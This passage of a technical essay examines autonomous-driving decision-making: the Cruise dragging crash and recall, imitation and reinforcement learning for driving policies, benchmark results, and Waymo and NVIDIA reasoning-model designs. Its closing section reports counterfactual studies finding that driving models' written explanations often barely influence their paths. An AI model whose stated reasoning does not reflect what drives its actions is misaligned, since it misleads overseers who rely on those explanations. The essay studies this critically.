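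All of this assumes that the car can move without hurting anyone. The designer of the rule for side impacts presumably assumed that whatever touches the side of a car ends up next to it, not under it. The rule was a reflex of the kind Russell describes, in that its designer had worked out the right action beforehand. Once a person was under the car, not hurting her further mattered far more than clearing the lane, but the software never compared the two. Only the choice of goal was a reflex. The software planned the manoeuvre itself, including where to stop, using a list of obstacles that did not include her.

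### Would better perception have been enough?

A simpler explanation is that the car made a reasonable decision from bad information. Exponent identifies the car's error about the impact location as the root cause of the second movement, and a correct location would have led to an emergency stop. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera from the impact until the final stop, but the software only briefly detected them and never classified or tracked them. Better perception would therefore have prevented this particular dragging.

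A correct map would have had the same effect, but the decision was poor even on the information the software had. The software treated every object other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user, so it had in effect registered a collision with a person. Exponent therefore found that the unstable classification did not affect its response after the impact. The anti-lock brakes had also reacted as the wheel went over her. The software had no reliable position for the person the car had just hit, yet its rule still allowed the car to drive off.

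Perception is also at its worst just after a crash, when a person may be lying where the car's body blocks its sensors. A planner could allow for this by weighing the risk of dragging someone against the harm of blocking the lane. If dragging someone counts as 1,000 and blocking a lane for a minute counts as 1, the car should move only when the chance that someone is under it is below 0.1%. The chance is surely higher than that after a collision with a person the sensors can no longer detect. As with the discarded paths in the Autoware example, the calculation works only if the software keeps the missing person in its model of the scene.

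A better automatic response could have prevented the dragging without requiring the car to weigh its options. In both papers, Koopman argues that after hitting a possible pedestrian the car should wait for a remote assistant before moving. Cruise's assistants in Arizona were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. The car had contacted them automatically but did not wait for an answer, and it was already pulling over by the time they could see the scene. One later recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps." Waiting would have delayed the traffic behind by perhaps only half a minute.

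This is a strong argument against the idea that only a car with an explicit objective could have behaved properly here. But the waiting rule would also need exceptions, such as one for a car that has stopped on a railway crossing. Its designers would have to anticipate them, just as Cruise's designers would have had to anticipate a pedestrian who lands in front of the car and registers as a side impact.

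### The recall and its software change

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve the cars' ability to detect pedestrians underneath them or beyond the area right next to them. According to Quinn Emanuel's review, the chief executive and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the fleet's overall safety record, and the chief executive called the crash an "edge case". Koopman replies that a car could quite foreseeably throw a pedestrian into another lane. The combination of errors in San Francisco was certainly unusual, but a rule that the car must stay put after hitting a person does not depend on anyone predicting how the person got there.

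On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023), partly because Cruise had not told officials about the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise stopped running its driverless cars on 26 October. It later offered $75,000 to settle a separate state case over incomplete disclosure.

In November the company recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) locates the defect in the collision detection subsystem, which could make the car pull over when it should stay still, particularly after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground. Cruise said that with the updated subsystem the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. It did not explain whether the update locates impacts more accurately, changes the response to a side impact or makes the car wait for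 a person. The first change would improve perception but leave the old rule in place, whereas the other two would make the car safer even when it misjudges where it has hit someone.

The recall dealt only with what the car did after a collision, not with its acceleration towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk or the planner's failure to consider a crash between two other road users. NHTSA had already opened a wider investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, prompted by two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

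## Driving policies trained on human recordings

Cruise's engineers had to decide in advance how a car should respond to a side impact, and they did not foresee a person under the bumper. With imitation learning, engineers don't have to foresee as much. They record people driving and train a neural network to copy them. The network can then handle situations for which nobody wrote a rule, provided that the recordings contain something similar, but emergencies are the situations that recordings are least likely to contain.

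### Copying a driver

Each training example pairs what the vehicle observed at one moment with what the driver did next. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a Waymo planner trained on about 26 million such examples, equal to 60 days of continuous driving. The network receives an overhead map, 80 metres square, that shows the lanes, traffic lights and intended route, boxes for other road users over the past second, and the car's own track over the past eight seconds. The network outputs ten future positions, 0.2 seconds apart, each with a heading and a speed. A separate controller turns them into steering and braking. Other networks start from camera images, and some output steering and braking directly.

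Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its choices are from the driver's. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, uses

L = −(1/N) Σ ln π(aᵢ|oᵢ)

Here π(aᵢ|oᵢ) is the probability the policy assigns to the driver's action aᵢ after observation oᵢ, and the sum runs over all N examples. If the driver braked, the example adds 0.11 to the sum when the policy gave braking a probability of 90%, and 4.6 when it gave 1%.

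This formula does not account for harm, so a path half a metre too far to the left receives the same penalty whether the space beside the car is empty or has a cyclist in it.

### A hundred million seconds

Russell illustrates the scale of the problem with a taxi driver who works eight hours a day, 350 days a year, for ten years. That comes to about 100 million seconds, and a fatal error could happen in any of them. A policy that drove acceptably in 99.9999% of those seconds would still drive badly in about 100 of them.

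ChauffeurNet's 60 days of driving data contain about 5 million seconds, a twentieth of the time a taxi driver spends driving in ten years. A hazard that the taxi driver meets five times in those ten years has roughly a one-in-four chance of appearing in a dataset that size. A larger fleet would record it many times, but the training loss, L, is an average over all examples. If one example in a million is an emergency and the network gives braking only a 1% chance there, the mistake adds 0.0000046 to L. Raising the network's confidence in ordinary examples from 90% to 91% lowers L by 0.011, over two thousand times as much. The network can therefore reach a low loss while learning almost nothing about emergencies.

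Recordings of careful drivers also don't show a network what the drivers are avoiding. Bansal and colleagues' data, for example, contained no real collisions.

### How small mistakes accumulate

Recordings show what good drivers do from the positions they get into. Once the network drives by itself, a small steering error can put the car closer to the kerb than any driver in the data was. Its next decision is then less reliable, which may take the car further off course.

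Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while the situation is familiar, and drives badly at every step after its first mistake. A mistake at the first of T steps spoils all T, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is roughly

ε·T + ε·(T − 1) + … + ε·1 ≈ εT²/2

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that, if the penalty for each step is at most 1, a policy trained to imitate an expert accumulates a total penalty at most εT² higher than the expert's. Here T is the number of steps, and ε is the policy's average error rate in the situations the expert encounters. The bound describes the worst case, in which the policy never recovers from a mistake.

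A policy that makes ten decisions a second and errs once in 10,000 decisions would average 0.06 bad steps per minute (600 steps) if each mistake affected only one step, but about 18 if it never recovered from a mistake. Over two minutes, the first figure doubles to 0.12, while the second almost quadruples to 69. If the policy always recovered within two seconds, it would average about 1.2 bad steps per minute, so teaching recovery reduces bad steps more than a modest cut in the error rate does.

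This arithmetic applies less well when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, because two seconds contain only 20 steps, too few for much error to accumulate. The danger comes from ε, the error at each step, which is no longer small because the network has hardly any examples to copy. Accumulated error matters mainly before the pedestrian appears, when it can bring the car to the van too fast or too close.

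DAgger, an established remedy for compounding errors, lets the learner drive, asks an expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. Under suitable assumptions, the total error then grows roughly in proportion to the number of time steps. But the expert must supply answers for many situations, including near-crashes that would be dangerous to stage on a real road.

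### The brake light on the dashboard

Giving an imitator more information can make it drive worse. To explain why, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe two identical networks that learn from the same recordings. One network's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the light is on. The other network's images have the dashboard masked out, so it learns to brake for pedestrians. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still uses this as the classic example, treating the road hazard as the hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

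De Haan and colleagues used the car as an illustration and did not test it in an experiment, but a simple calculation shows how a policy could make this mistake and still closely match the recordings. Suppose a driver brakes once in a minute, for three seconds, and the camera takes ten images a second. If the brake light lags one image behind the pedal, a policy that brakes only when the light is on disagrees with the driver in two of the 600 images, the one where braking starts and the one just after it ends. It is right 99.7% of the time. When the policy drives on its own, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after the brake is pressed.

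The experiments used five simpler tasks: driving a car up a hill by rocking it back and forth, controlling a one-legged hopping robot, and playing three Atari games. In each task, the researchers gave some networks the expert's previous action as an extra input, for example as a number in the corner of the game screen. These networks either needed many more demonstrations to match the networks without the extra input or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the number on the screen predicted the expert's recorded moves better than the network without it, but played worse.

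De Haan and colleagues cite driving results that Dequan Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past path predicted demonstrations kept out of the training data better than one without it. But when the two networks drove, the one that received the path covered about half as much distance as the other and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other. This is consistent with causal confusion, although Wang's team had not set out to test for it.

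To fix this, the researchers first train a single network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, which amounts to training one policy for every guess about which inputs matter. They then run some of these policies, record each one's total reward, and increasingly favour the subsets that score well. After tens of trials on the hill and hopping tasks, this method found the correct inputs and performed nearly as well as networks that had never received the misleading one. It also worked in Pong and one other Atari game, and helped in the third. Asking an expert about situations where the policies disagreed instead worked on the two simpler tasks but not on the Atari games.

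De Haan and colleagues had not tested the method on realistic driving. To use it, a developer would have to let wrong policies drive, which is acceptable only in simulation. The method also needs a reward measuring how each action turned out, while recordings show only which action the driver took.

### ChauffeurNet's invented mistakes

Bansal and colleagues had encountered the same problem with stop signs. A network that receives the car's past track can learn to stop only when the car is already slowing down. They hid the track in half the training examples, so the network had to learn to stop from other cues. In a later test, they removed the stop signs from 20 simulated scenes and the other vehicles from another 20, and the trained network changed its behaviour correctly every time.

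Even with the track hidden, pure imitation failed in difficult scenes. The researchers therefore altered recorded drives by shifting the car up to half a metre and turning it by up to 60 degrees, then drew a smooth path back to the original route. These examples taught the network to recover. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, which gave the network the bad outcomes that the recordings lacked. An added collision loss penalised them:

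L_coll = (1/n) Σ B(x)·O(x)

B(x) is the predicted probability that the car will cover point x on the map, O(x) is 1 if another road user is at x and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of points. The researchers also switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples to keep the network from copying the invented mistakes.

They tested each version in simulation on 20 variations of each hard situation. When a parked car partly blocked the road, the final version hit it in 10% of runs, and every other version hit it in about half. When the self-driving car started off-centre and at an angle approaching a bend, the pure-imitation version never recovered and the final version always did. Behind a slow car, however, the final version twice tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road.

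ChauffeurNet also drove a real car, but Bansal and colleagues acknowledged that it did not yet fully match conventional planners. They found that a version trained by pure imitation drove far worse than the final version but stayed closer to recorded human paths on 10,000 test examples, so comparison with fixed recordings ranked the two in the wrong order.

### Adding a reward

Four years later, another Waymo team replaced the invented mistakes with real trial and error in simulation. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained policies on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their training maximised the sum of two terms:

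expected total reward + λ · E[ln π(a|s)]

The second term, weighted by λ, encourages imitation. It has the most influence in ordinary traffic, where examples are plentiful, while the reward matters most where they run out. The reward is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and from the road edge, and falls as either distance drops below that. It ignores speed, so a collision at walking pace gets the same reward as one at 50 km/h, even though speed accounts for most of the harm a collision does.

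The researchers ranked scenes with a classifier that predicted whether Waymo's own planner would crash or nearly crash, and trained all four policies on the hardest tenth. In the table, a failure is a ten-second run in which the car collides with something or leaves the road, and progress is the distance it covers compared with the human driver.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress |
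|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combination cut failures by 38% compared with the better imitation method. Across all scenes, it did slightly worse than that method. It also covered noticeably less ground, so part of the gain may come from driving more timidly.

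Overly cautious driving is hard to judge in this simulation because the other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. In a sample of 40 of the combined policy's failures, 15 were collisions in which a replayed road user hit the car when it was not where the human driver had been, though a real driver might have braked. At one junction, the car controlled by the policy trained with reinforcement learning alone slowed down and was hit from behind. The reward included no penalty for the risk of the hard stop itself.

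### Practising with traffic that reacts

Newer methods train the driving policy among simulated road users that respond to the car's actions. *MAPLE* (Yasarla, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) starts with a driving model built on a language model and has it predict the next moments of a scene in its internal representation, without generating images. The car and several nearby vehicles each choose actions, the model predicts the result, and the process repeats for eight steps. Training rewards progress along the route and long runs without a collision, and penalises a short time to collision. It also rewards the simulated drivers for behaving differently from one another, so that the car meets timid and pushy drivers that the recordings may not contain.

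The team tested the model on Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark on which UniAD did badly. The benchmark's driving score, out of 100, combines route completion with penalties for infractions. The basic model scored 68.1, and learning to predict the next moment raised this to 70.4. Imitation over several steps of the model's own predicted futures raised it to 77.5, and adding rewards for the car's own driving raised it to 80.4. Adding varied, reactive traffic raised it to 85.2. The multi-step imitation added more than twice as much as the first use of reward, which suggests that much of the benefit of closed-loop training comes from the model's practice in recovering from its own errors.

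### Emergency braking in Bench2Drive

Emergencies are rare in recorded driving, so Bench2Drive stages them in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its standard training set has 1,000 short clips covering 44 kinds of scenario, such as a car ahead braking hard. A program drives the car in these clips, so models trained on them imitate a program rather than a person. The test uses 220 other routes, each built around one such scenario. One group of routes tests emergency braking and is scored by the percentage a model completes successfully.

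The results below come from Yasarla and colleagues and from Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the second group replaced part of three existing models.

| Model | How it learned to choose its speed | Emergency-braking score |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | Imitation | 18.6 |
| VAD, modified | Scoring of possible speeds | 55.0 |
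| UniAD | Imitation | 21.7 |
| UniAD, modified | Scoring of possible speeds | 68.3 |
| HiP-AD | Imitation | 83.3 |
| SimLingo | Imitation of a rule-based program | 88.3 |
| MAPLE | Imitation and reinforcement learning | 90.0 |
| TFv6 | Imitation of a rule-based program | 91.7 |
| TFv6, modified | Scoring of possible speeds | 75.0 |

The percentages are consistent with a group of about 60 routes, so the top scores differ by only one or two routes. TFv6 scored highest with imitation learning alone, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning is necessary.

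This is partly because TFv6 copied a rule-based program that always makes the same choice in the same scene. The program gets exact positions from the simulator, but only for what TFv6's own cameras can see. UniAD and VAD copied a program trained by reinforcement learning. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran each teacher three times through one hard-braking scene, the rule-based program produced identical speeds, while the other program's speeds varied by about 3 m/s. A network trained on conflicting responses to the same scene learns to average them. HiP-AD reached 83.3 with the less consistent teacher, so a better design can make up for much of the inconsistency.

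Human drivers also vary, and a teacher that receives exact positions exists only in simulation. The high scores therefore show that a network can learn to brake in emergencies when it is trained on thousands of consistent examples, which recordings of ordinary driving do not provide.

In *Comfortably Stuck*, much the same team (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's standard controller often overrides a model's steering and aims the car at the next point on the route. On a ten-route subset, switching off this override cut UniAD's driving score from 53.4 to 19.8 and left VAD's unchanged. A dummy policy that used no sensors and drove at a constant 18 km/h scored 48.6. The override can also replace a sharp swerve with a gentler turn, so the benchmark may hide a model's ability to steer around an obstacle as well as its inability to stay on the road. Bench2Drive's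 comfort score, which might have exposed needless hard braking, mostly measured how long a car stood still.

### Real emergencies and human judges

Waymo's collection of rare scenes comes from real driving rather than a simulator. Xu and colleagues filtered its 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long, from millions of miles. For part of the collection, trained raters scored three possible paths at each critical moment, each out of ten. They deducted two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, and could deduct more at their discretion. A model's planned path gets the score of the rated path it matches best. The score falls as the plan departs from that path, but never below four.

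Several competitors used reinforcement learning. Poutine, whose reward was the raters' score, reached 7.99. AutoVLA, whose reward was closeness to the recorded path, reached 7.56, while HMVLM reached 7.74 without reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps most when the reward matches the final measure, but the comparison is only suggestive because the models also differed in their training data.

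The score is also too coarse for judging an emergency stop. At speeds above about 40 km/h, a plan can be four metres too far forward after three seconds and still get full marks. In the example of the pedestrian 25 metres ahead, the faster-reacting car stopped only four metres short of the pedestrian. The test also uses fixed recordings, so braking late doesn't change what happens next.

### Tesla's end-to-end system

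Tesla has put an end-to-end model in customers' cars for use under the driver's supervision. It has published little about how the model was trained and no results that outsiders could compare with these. In an October 2025 conference talk, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, described a single network that turns camera images and other inputs into steering and acceleration. He argued that human values are very hard to write down as code and easier to learn from data. One of his examples was a car that must either drive through a large puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid it.

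NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas in October 2024, after four crashes in which Full Self-Driving was on and sun glare, fog or dust reduced visibility. One of the crashes, in Arizona in November 2023, killed a pedestrian. It happened before Tesla switched to the end-to-end design, so it is not evidence about the new system. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation, covering about 2.9 million vehicles, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights and entering the opposing lane.

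Opening an investigation does not establish that a defect exists, and a count of reports gives no failure rate without the distance driven. The two cases also suggest different weaknesses. In glare or dust, the cameras may never have captured the hazard. Running a red light that the cameras could capture would be a failure of decision, but in a network without separate stages for perception and decision, even Tesla's engineers may find it hard to tell which failed.

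### Does the reward end up in the car?

Elluswamy's argument holds only if a network can learn values from examples. Russell claims that many trained agents hold no objective, which suggests that the network learns only the behaviour. Following Russell's argument, one could test this by changing only the objective and seeing whether the car drives differently without retraining.

Lu and colleagues' policy fails this test. During training, one network estimates the future reward of each action, and another learns to choose actions with high estimates. Only the second network is needed to drive. To make the driving less timid, the researchers added a small reward for progress and retrained the policy. MAPLE likewise simulates futures only during training, so in both cases the reward shaped a policy that acts without evaluating future outcomes as it drives.

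The modified versions of UniAD, VAD and TFv6 come closer to containing an objective. They still learn their path by imitation, but for speed the network rates seven options, from 0 to 12 m/s, for the risk of a collision, of running a red light and of missing a stop sign. A simple rule then picks one of the speeds that pass a threshold, or brakes if none does. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues changed only this rule, so that it picked the fastest safe speed instead of the middle one. Without retraining, the modified UniAD drove much faster. Its efficiency score rose from 176 to 253, but its driving score fell from 74.3 to 69.5. An engineer can therefore adjust the system's preference for speed separately from the network.

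The network's idea of danger is fixed in training. It learned its collision ratings from labels that recorded whether the car, at a given speed, would come within a metre of someone during the next second (two seconds for TFv6). At 12 m/s, someone crossing 15 metres ahead does not count against keeping that speed. This is just about adequate on a dry road, where the car can brake at 7 m/s² and stop in about 10 metres, but on a wet road it brakes at 4 m/s² and needs 18 metres. To account for this, the engineers would have to make new labels and retrain the network, just as the designer of the 30-metre rule would have to change the number. When the engineers tried a longer horizon on UniAD, its score on a ten-route test fell slightly because its predictions of other road users were less reliable further into the future.

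Including more of the objective did not always improve braking, either. The change more than tripled UniAD's emergency-braking score, but TFv6 succeeded on about ten fewer routes, down from 55. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues argue that TFv6 had little left to gain because its teacher was so consistent, but this explains a lack of improvement better than a decline.

A purely reflexive policy, trained to copy a consistent rule-based program, thus has the best emergency-braking score in the table. But Bench2Drive's training clips and test routes come from the same kinds of scenario, and Russell's objection concerns circumstances that training did not cover. A fairer test would be to train both versions of TFv6 on dry roads, then test them with half the grip and give the new grip value to any part of the software that can use it. Neither version currently has such a part, so both would probably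 brake too late.

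## Fast driving models paired with slower reasoning models

A driving network trained only on recordings may have no examples of a car on fire. Developers train vision-language models on huge collections of images and text, which almost certainly include burning cars, so these models can answer questions about a picture and recognise scenes that driving data barely covers. But they are large and slow, which is a problem for a car that has 0.8 seconds to start braking. Some developers therefore pair a fast network that drives with a vision-language model that interprets the scene. Waymo and the chipmaker NVIDIA connect the two in different ways.

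### Waymo's fast and slow parts

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) outlines the model that drives its cars. According to *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025), the company was trying to rebuild trust after several incidents in which pets died.

The fast part, the Sensor Fusion Encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of objects, some labels for the scene, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that other parts of the network are trained to interpret. The slow part, the Driving VLM, uses camera images. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and then fine-tuned it on driving data. Both parts feed a World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.

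Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are otherwise clear. The fast part can detect that there is room to drive past. The slow part can add a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. According to Waymo's slides from 2026, the slow part sends embeddings, labels, text and rationales to the decoder.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls vision-language models "too slow for real-time control" and says they lack spatial awareness on their own. They supply "hints", such as what a police officer's hand signals mean at the site of a collision. Neither account gives a latency for the fast or the slow model.

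Waymo trains all the parts of its driving system together, as UniAD's developers did. The resulting models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses them to train smaller "student" models that do the driving. This process is called distillation. Waymo also trains its driving model by reinforcement learning in simulation, where another model, the Critic, flags poor driving. The simulations include events that a fleet rarely records. Waymo (2026) uses artificial camera and lidar images to show its simulated car evading a vehicle travelling in the wrong direction.

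### Alpamayo's explanation before each path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a vision-language-action model, a vision-language model that also outputs the vehicle's motion. The same model does both the slow reasoning and the planning. Every time it plans a path, it first writes a short explanation, for example that the car should move slightly right to avoid construction barriers.

The inputs are images from several cameras, the car's own recent motion and, optionally, route instructions. A smaller network called the action expert then generates the path as 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, a tenth of a second apart. With o for the observations, r for the explanation and a for the path, the model works in this order:

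p(r, a | o) = p(r | o) · p(a | r, o)

The last factor contains both the explanation r and the images o. The action expert receives the main model's stored internal state for both, so it can use the explanation, but the design doesn't require it to.

NVIDIA trained the model in three stages. The model first learned to predict paths from a collection that includes 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. It then learned to imitate explanations as well as paths, using 700,000 video segments. Each explanation names a driving decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes, and the causes of that decision. Labellers could cite only what was visible in the two seconds before the decision, because someone who has watched the whole clip may explain a manoeuvre by something that had not yet happened. Other AI models wrote most of these explanations, and people verified about a tenth.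 The last stage used reinforcement learning to reward good explanations, agreement between explanation and path, and safe, smooth paths close to the human driver's.

These explanations state a decision and its causes but don't compare the outcomes of braking and swerving, so writing one is not lookahead in Russell's sense.

NVIDIA has since developed a large model and a small one. Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights came out in August 2026 according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, has 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It is mainly used to teach smaller models and label recordings. Alpamayo 2 Edge, described in NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), has two billion parameters and is meant to run inside the car. It writes an explanation only when the scene requires one.

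### How far the car travels while the model works

At 50 km/h a car covers 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds and about 14 metres in a second. The table converts NVIDIA's published times into distances at this speed. Those times cover the steps from camera image to planned path, but not braking. The last row is an assumption, included for comparison.

| Model | Hardware | Latency | Distance at 50 km/h |
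|---|---|---|---|
| Path only, no explanation | Workstation graphics card | 29 ms | 0.4 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Same card | 99 ms | 1.4 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, writing the path like text | Same card | 312 ms | 4.3 m |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | In-car computer | 160–190 ms | 2.2–2.6 m |
| A large model consulted separately | Assumed | 1,000 ms | 13.9 m |

Alpamayo-R1 takes 70 of its 99 milliseconds to generate an explanation of 40 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An explanation ten times as long would take 0.7 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 10 metres. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also concludes that long verbal reasoning is too slow for real-time driving, which is one reason developers have moved towards shorter forms.

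Even a 70-millisecond delay can matter, because braking a metre later can turn a near miss into an impact at 13 km/h. The explanation has to improve the choice of manoeuvre often enough to make up for the delay.

A separate slow model, like Waymo's, does not delay the fast one, but its guidance arrives late. If the car must wait for that guidance before braking, the slow model's processing time adds to the response delay. If the fast model and the brakes take half a second to respond, waiting another second for the slow model lengthens the stopping distance at 50 km/h from 21 metres to 35, so the car hits a pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead. At 100 km/h, the distance grows from 69 metres to 97.

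The slower model has plenty of time to assess the burning vehicle. If the fire is visible from 150 metres and the car is travelling at about 50 km/h, an answer that takes three seconds still leaves about 108 metres. The officer directing traffic will usually be there for minutes, which is also long enough.

The Cruise collision left enough time for a slow model at some points but not at others. The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, early enough for a driver who reacted within two seconds to stop. A slow model that answered in one second, with half a second for everything else, would also have been in time. Once she had landed in the robotaxi's lane, only 0.78 seconds remained, too little for any slow model to help. After the robotaxi hit her, there would have been time again if it had stayed where it was for a second or two instead of pulling away after a twentieth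 of a second. But nobody has shown that a vision-language model would have recognised a person under the car.

A slow model probably helps most with emergencies before they begin. Suppose it detects an ice-cream seller among a row of parked vans and prompts the car to slow from 50 to 30 km/h. With the same half-second delay before braking, the car's stopping distance falls from 21 metres to 9. The prompt is still useful a second later because children may still run into the street. A position estimate that old is useless, since a car at 50 km/h has moved 14 metres in that time.

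### Results on rare scenarios

NVIDIA compared small versions of Alpamayo-R1, each with half a billion parameters, on recorded scenes it considered challenging. Each model proposed six paths covering six seconds and was scored on the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six. The version that only predicted paths was off by 0.99 metres, and the version that also wrote explanations was off by 0.87. A version that named its manoeuvres in a few standard terms, without giving causes, was off by 0.93, which is about half the improvement.

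NVIDIA also ran a closed-loop test of 75 simulated scenarios, each 20 seconds long, which it had chosen for their dense interactions with other road users:

| Measure | Path only | Alpamayo-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Runs with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Kilometres between such events | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| Same, ignoring encounters that were not the car's fault | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

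The improvement in staying on the road looks real. The paper's "25% reduction" in close encounters amounts to about one scenario in 75, well within the margin of error, and the last row shows no difference. The test is also a weak measure of emergency manoeuvres, because the other road users repeated their recorded movements. NVIDIA also excluded any event in which the car had strayed more than four metres from the recorded path, where the artificial images become unreliable, so a large swerve could be missing from the results.

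Increasing model size has helped only modestly since then. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo 2 Super on 913 reconstructed scenes, where it scored 1.50 ± 0.13, against 1.37 ± 0.10 for Alpamayo 1.5, a model less than a third of its size. On 1,434 challenging recordings, its path error was 0.911 metres, compared with 0.916 for Alpamayo 1.5. Reinforcement learning in a closed-loop simulator seems to help more. NVIDIA reports that it improved Alpamayo 2 Edge's driving by 48.9% over the best version without it. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* says closed-loop training is valuable because it exposes compounding errors, the familiar weakness of policies that copy recordings.

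Waymo has the better evidence from real roads. By December 2025 its cars had driven well over 100 million miles without a driver, and it reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. But that record is for the whole system. Waymo has not published a comparison of its cars with and without the slower reasoning model, so outsiders cannot tell how much that model contributes to safety.

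### A separate check on the path

Neither company gives the learned model final control over the car's path. In Waymo's cars, a validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. It can do this because the driving model outputs specific objects and road features, as well as embeddings, and the layer can test a path against them.

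Waymo calls this layer independent, but it is also an AI system, and it uses some signals from the driving model. If the driving model misses a pedestrian, a check that relies on the same list of objects may approve a path that runs into that person. The layer also can't replace the slower reasoning model. It would approve a path past the burning vehicle because the lane is clear and the path breaks no physical limit.

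NVIDIA runs an end-to-end system for ordinary driving alongside what it calls a classical safety stack, which is software built by conventional methods. According to TechDefused, engineers can trace everything the safety stack does, and an evaluator continually selects which of the two systems controls the car. Making that selection is hard in an emergency, because if the evaluator switches late, the classical system takes over when the car is already too close to the hazard, much as Uber's operator did in Tempe.

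The Mercedes-Benz CLA, the first car with this arrangement, uses it for driver assistance, so a person remains responsible. NVIDIA (2026) plans to launch robotaxis with Uber in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in the first half of 2027. *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* (Potter, October 2026) reported that none of NVIDIA's European projects was in full commercial service. Alpamayo therefore has no public safety record to compare with Waymo's.

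### Does the explanation cause the path?

If a model generates text explaining that the car is slowing for a pedestrian, and the car slows, the text may have influenced the planned path. Or the model may have produced both the text and the path from the images, in which case the car would have slowed regardless of the text. Researchers test which is true by changing the text while keeping the images the same.

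In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models by deleting each model's explanation or rewriting it to state a different decision. They measured how far the path moved on average, then subtracted the movement caused by merely paraphrasing the explanation. For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras.

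| Model | Explanation deleted | Decision changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

ORION needs some text in the slot but does not respond to its meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 does, though the effect is only a fifth as large as that of blanking the cameras. Changing the meaning moved the endpoint of its planned path by 2.1 metres on average. For comparison, a car travelling at 50 km/h that stops instead of carrying on ends up about 75 metres further back after 6.4 seconds. Many of the test scenes involved smaller decisions than that, but 2.1 metres would still be a surprisingly small average if the text controlled the path.

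*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even weaker link between a model's reasoning and the path it chooses. The researchers gave Alpamayo 1.5 and OpenREAD contradictory explanations of the same scene, one prescribing emergency braking and the other hard acceleration. As long as the models had camera images or the car's recent motion, the paths were nearly identical. The researchers call the reasoning "functionally decorative" and found that it had no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5, whereas Manalu and colleagues found a modest one. The two teams edited the reasoning differently, which may explain the disagreement. In both experiments, the camera images affected the path far more than the text did.

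Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object that an explanation had named. The new explanations no longer mentioned it, which is encouraging because it means the text depends on the scene. However, the path did not always change when the explanation did. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 changed its explanation from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

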